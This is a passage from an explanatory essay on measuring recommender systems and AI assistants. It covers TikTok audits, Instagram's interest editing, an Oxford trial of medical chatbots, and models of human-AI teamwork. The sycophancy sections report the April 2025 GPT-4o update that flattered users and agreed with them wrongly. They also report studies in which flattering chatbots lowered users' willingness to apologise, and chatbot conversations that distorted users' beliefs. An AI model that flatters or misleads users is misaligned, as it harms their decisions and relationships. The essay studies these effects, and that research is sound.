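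In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of what clones saw if they kept watching them, 16% if they skipped them, and 4.75% if they marked them "not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. The button cut cooking videos by 84% compared with watching and by 70% compared with skipping, which a person who has lost interest would probably do anyway. Both reductions are far above the 11% Mozilla found for the button of the same name on YouTube. However, the two studies differ in platform, year and users. The scripted accounts marked every video on a single topic, which few people would do.

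Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times for each topic. After showing disinterest over 200 videos, some accounts began watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse when such an account saw significantly more of the topic than a twin that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
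|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. The accounts had started watching the topic again, and a service with a low barrier to exit should respond when a user's interest returns. But a gambler who has told TikTok to stop showing betting videos, and then watches a few in a weak moment, might want the earlier request to stand. Watching a video and rejecting its topic are conflicting evidence of what the user wants, and the experiment doesn't show which should take priority.

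The audit also can't show that the button satisfies people. Part of the problem is that users have to open the "share" menu or press and hold on a video to find it. Kaplan and colleagues stress that the button can have a statistically clear effect even when users complain that nothing changed, because they may expect a topic to disappear when it only becomes rarer.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small changes to the script, such as a slightly different topic, could also change the results. Data that the researchers obtained under European privacy law suggested that in some set-ups TikTok might not have counted the sock-puppet accounts' explicit actions. If a button appears to have no effect in an audit, the reason may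 therefore be that the platform was ignoring the test account's actions.

### Interests that users can edit

Besides buttons for single videos, Instagram has a "Your Algorithm" page that lists the interests it has inferred. Users can remove these or add others in their own words. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), who helped build the system at Meta, describe it in *CLEAR*. The system gives a user's edits precedence over anything it later infers from behaviour, so on Instagram the gambler's request would stand until the gambler withdrew it.

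In a review of 7,261 displayed interests, 393 users accepted about 88.5% as accurate. The list is accurate partly because it is short. Requiring at least three past actions as support for an interest raised precision from 69.9% to 77.4% against a reference profile, but lowered the share of reference interests that stayed on the list from 46.2% to 28.7%. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% (about one in twenty of all displayed interests) came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and another 29% had been passing interests.

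Users were shown a matching video later the same day for an average of 79.6% of the interests they added. That figure overstates the effect of the edit, because the ordinary recommender would have served some of those videos anyway. To measure the difference, Guo and colleagues at Meta randomly assigned users to versions with parts of the system switched off. The complete system added 33.5 percentage points. Of these, 13.7 came from searching specifically for videos on the new interest, 11.1 from reserving places near the top of the feed, and 8.7 from raising the videos' ranking scores. The researchers removed the parts in a fixed order, and another order might divide the total differently.

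Removing an interest is closer to what the "not interested" button does. A separate randomised test compared the existing filter alone with the filter plus a penalty for videos similar to the unwanted topic. The penalty reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8% on the same day and by 24% after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so without the underlying rate, outsiders can't tell whether a removed topic comes back rarely or most of the time.

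Users had mixed reactions to videos that matched an interest they had declared. They liked 11.55% of these videos, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, and the ratio of positive to negative feedback taps was more than twice as high. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the videos may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, a company that ranks by watch time would count the shorter viewing time against a feature that gives people more of what they say they want.

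### What a rating log leaves out

All these experiments record what the service showed, which a rating log does not. If the former chef rates less and less cookery, a record of the feed can show whether the service stopped recommending it. A cloned account that keeps watching cookery would show how much of the change the chef's behaviour caused.

These methods have different limits. Scripted accounts have no tastes, so they can show how TikTok responds to users but not how it changes them. A reachability calculation gives the best result that any ratings could achieve, but it doesn't predict what people will do. Instagram's experiments start from a change that a real user has declared, which is the evidence most needed to measure the barrier to exit, but only Meta can run them.

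Rating logs have one advantage over these experiments: they cover more time. The TikTok accounts received 600 feed videos each, Instagram's longest follow-up of removed interests lasted 28 days, and Mozilla tracked its volunteers for about seven months. The Amazon book ratings cover twenty years. If a recommender shaped users' tastes slowly over several years, the effect could appear in such a log but in none of these experiments.

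## Scoring a person and an AI assistant together

Chatbots such as ChatGPT pose the same measurement problem as recommenders. Developers usually test the language model behind a chatbot by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Like an offline accuracy score, the result measures the model alone, not how well a person does with its help or whether the person, on reflection, wanted that help.

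Suppose the former chef, now a teacher, needs a lesson plan. Given a full description of the class, an assistant writes a plan that an inspector would score 9 out of 10. If the teacher leaves out half of the description, the plan would score 7, which is still better than the 5 the teacher would have managed alone. But the teacher may have hoped to learn how to plan lessons. A term of ready-made plans wouldn't teach that, and neither the 9 nor the 7 measures whether the teacher has learned it.

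### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a capable model can fail to help its users. In this trial, led by the University of Oxford, 1,298 adults in the UK each received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

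The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to get help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, 343 from Meta's Llama 3 and 314 from Cohere's Command R+. The other 301 formed a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

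| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

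Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, so its success rate was at most about 48%.

Information got lost at two points. First, users often told the model too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of what the model needed. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

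Users were also poor at picking out the relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than someone choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

Comparing users' scores with those of the models working alone probably overstates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. The models received the whole scenario in the doctors' words, while participants had to decide what to pass on. An answer also counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours long answers. Neither problem affects the comparison with the control group, which answered the same questions under the same rules. The participants weren't ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more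 carefully. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users more or only widen the gap between what the models score alone and what people score with them.

### When the less accurate model is the better partner

People can make good use of an imperfect model if they know when to distrust it. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described this with a simple model of teamwork. An AI system recommends a decision and reports how confident it is. The person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case without it. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving a case costs $\lambda$ in time and effort. If the person is right with probability $a$ when solving a case, accepting is the better choice whenever

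$$\text{confidence} \ge a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

The article's main experiments use $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. With these values, the person accepts any recommendation with a confidence of at least 75%. Suppose model A reports 90% confidence in each of 100 cases and gets 90 right. Model B reports close to 100% confidence in 80 cases and gets 78 of them right. In the other 20, it reports 50% confidence and gets 10 right.

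| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 90% | 88% |
| Cases the person accepts | 100 (10 wrong) | 80 (2 wrong) |
| Cases the person solves | 0 | 20 (none wrong) |
| Correct final decisions | 90 | 98 |
| Team utility | 90 − 10 = 80 | 78 − 2 + 10 = 86 |

Model B makes more errors, but ten of its twelve are in cases where its low confidence prompts the person to check. The person accepts all ten of model A's errors. Model B's advantage depends on the person as well as on the model, so team utility is a hybrid metric. If the effort of solving a case took more than 0.8 off team utility, model A would be the better partner. Model A would also be better for a person whose own answers were no more accurate than a coin toss, because that person would accept all of the model's answers and team utility with model B would fall to 76.

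Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise expected team utility instead of accuracy. They used four real datasets: two about credit, one about reoffending and one about patient deaths. Expected utility, which they calculated from the models' confidence, mostly rose, but utility based on whether the decisions were right fell on all four. On one of the credit datasets and on the reoffending data, both measures ended at 0.5 per case, which is what the person would get by solving every case without help. The training had apparently produced models whose confidence was too low to be useful.

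No people took part in these experiments. The researchers assumed a rational user who could trust the model's stated confidence, whereas one participant in the Oxford trial relied on the impression that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The work therefore shows that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best partner, but it does not show that engineers know how to train a better one.

### Results across many experiments

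The Oxford result is an unfavourable case of a common pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone. Combinations brought gains when people were better than the AI at the task and losses when the AI was better.

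A person and an AI system together can score higher than the person alone but lower than the AI alone. If the person scores 60 on a test, the AI scores 80, and the two together score 75, the person has gained 15 points, but the combined score is 5 points below the AI's. A hospital deciding whether to automate a task should care about the 5-point loss, while someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot should care about the 15-point gain. In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots were worse at naming conditions than both the chatbots alone and people without chatbots.

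Trained professionals have this problem too. Bean and colleagues cite one experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors made slightly better diagnoses with a language model. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help.

A larger recent experiment found a modest benefit for the public. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of thirty, including investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing a sum with a stranger. For each task, participants were randomly assigned to decide alone or after chatting with a language model. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Because the tasks were written out, the participant and the model had the same clear problem to work on, which may be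 easier than describing one's own symptoms.

### Approval and flattery

GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial did no better than the control group but were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. Companies collect this kind of approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and may use it to train their models.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline tests generally looked good, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers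 said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs data can't be isolated from this episode. But it shows that offline and live tests can both favour a version that the developer soon rejects. The account doesn't include how many of the users who liked the new version later changed their minds.

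Controlled experiments give a better idea of what flattery does to people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three, with 2,405 participants in total, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, the people it endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the answers as better and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

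A company that ranked the two chatbots by user approval would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise. It is harder to judge whether that choice harms users, because some of the 800 participants may have been right not to apologise, and the researchers didn't ask them weeks later which conversation they were glad to have had. There was also no neutral chatbot to compare against, so part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise.

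*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, the longest of which followed 1,364 people in four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and the two groups spent about the same time with others.

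In another of these studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Many users of the sycophantic chatbot may therefore have got what they wanted from a conversation, even if they didn't get the best advice.

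#### Evidence that users resist flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a flattering chatbot pushes people further towards what they already meant to do. Before each chat, participants said which way they were leaning. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for that side than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without a chat. Of 249 researchers who made forecasts, 82% expected the opposite.

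The researchers also instructed one version of the chatbot to be more sycophantic. The flattery had some effect on participants, since the convergence almost vanished, but their opinions still didn't move apart. They found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it.

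These results are compatible with the experiments on personal advice. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, whereas the economic experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one that flattered more. People might like the usual amount of agreement but dislike more than that. The subject also matters, because a chatbot can contribute facts to a decision about shares, but its only source on a quarrel is usually the person describing it.

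Companies' training data are also less one-sided than the OpenAI episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose the best of several answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on thumbs-up data may therefore teach a model warranted agreement as well as flattery.

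How much people like advice can also be unrelated to whether it changes their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave.

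### Whether the person wanted the help

A joint performance score doesn't measure whether the person wanted the help. In the Oxford trial, a correct answer counted the same for someone who wanted a diagnosis as for someone who only wanted to know whether to see a doctor. Some tasks have no correct answer. If two people disagree about sharing money with a stranger and their choices become more similar after a chat, those choices don't show whether either person has moved towards what they would endorse on reflection.

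In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that didn't fit their own values. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

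In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. The researchers also found users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it. Some of them complained that "it wasn't me". This is close to the distinction between impulsive and reflective preference, because the users asked for the message and sent it before they disowned it. But such cases were very rare, and the data don't show that the people who regretted a message had earlier approved of it.

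Measuring regret also misses some harm. Most users who acted on false beliefs the chatbot had confirmed kept believing them. Others may have had regrets but not returned to the same conversation to say so. Relying on a chatbot isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people want to hand over a decision and are content with the result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that the high approval could reflect a lasting wish to defer.

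Asking people what they want before they get help prevents the help from influencing their answer. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The main analysis covers 944 people. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. A study that assigned everyone to a chatbot and averaged the ratings would have hidden this difference.

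But a single conversation with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had originally wanted a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI when the subject was personal. People's choices before and after a conversation can therefore differ, and neither is clearly their true preference. They may have discovered that the AI was better than they expected, or they may have got used to something convenient. Judging a recommender by tastes it helped to form raises the same problem.

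Early enjoyment isn't a reliable sign of lasting benefit either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people initially felt more positive when a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with them. The pleasure faded with repeated conversations, and after a month the researchers found no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

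People want different things, so one average can't describe them all. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. A teacher who wants a free evening and one who wants to learn might need different answers to the same request.

### Testing with real users

Several groups want developers to test models in conversation with people, which is called interactive evaluation. Bean and colleagues recommend it before a company releases a medical chatbot to the public. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of sycophancy before release. After its rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to let volunteers try some models early, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looked good.

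A test that covered all three quantities would combine parts of these studies. Researchers would score the model alone, then randomly assign people to do the same task with or without it. They would ask participants beforehand what kind of help they wanted, and some weeks later whether they were glad of the help they got. They could also ask directly about flattery, which a thumbs-up button doesn't let people report. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for this purpose, participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, so people can recognise strong flattery when asked about it.

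Testing people and an assistant together takes more work than running a benchmark. The Oxford team paid each participant only £2.25, or about £2,900 for the final sample, but they also needed seven doctors, ten new scenarios and three pilot studies. They replaced 98 people because the models failed to respond, and excluded 493 others who started but didn't finish. Longer trials demand more of participants. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, people logged their meals every day and talked to the chatbot at least five times a week. The chatbot temporarily lost access to the meal records, and the researchers had to retrain one of its models during the trial.

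#### Simulated users

Replacing the participants with language models would be faster and cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

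The simulation was optimistic, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios people find hard. The simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted real participants' choices of action, and had no relationship with how often participants named the right conditions. The researchers also selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but this ordinary benchmark was no better a guide. A model could score above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Newer models may play patients more convincingly, but an evaluator would need new human data to find out.

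#### Results that age

Results from human trials can be out of date by the time they appear. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026. The nutrition trial ran in May and June 2024, and its report came out in November 2025. A developer can update a model several times between data collection and publication, and each update may change how people use it as well as the information it can provide.

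One partial remedy is to find a quick test that predicts the result of the slow one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and measured how far each reply favoured the user's side. This quick test has some connection with people's decisions, because tasks with more one-sided first replies had shown less convergence in the experiment. All 102 models favoured the user's side, with no clear trend since 2024. This suggests that the main result may hold for newer models, though only another trial with people could confirm it. The quick test can also become outdated. The researchers used another language model to rate the replies, and its developer withdrew it before they had finished adding new models to the comparison.
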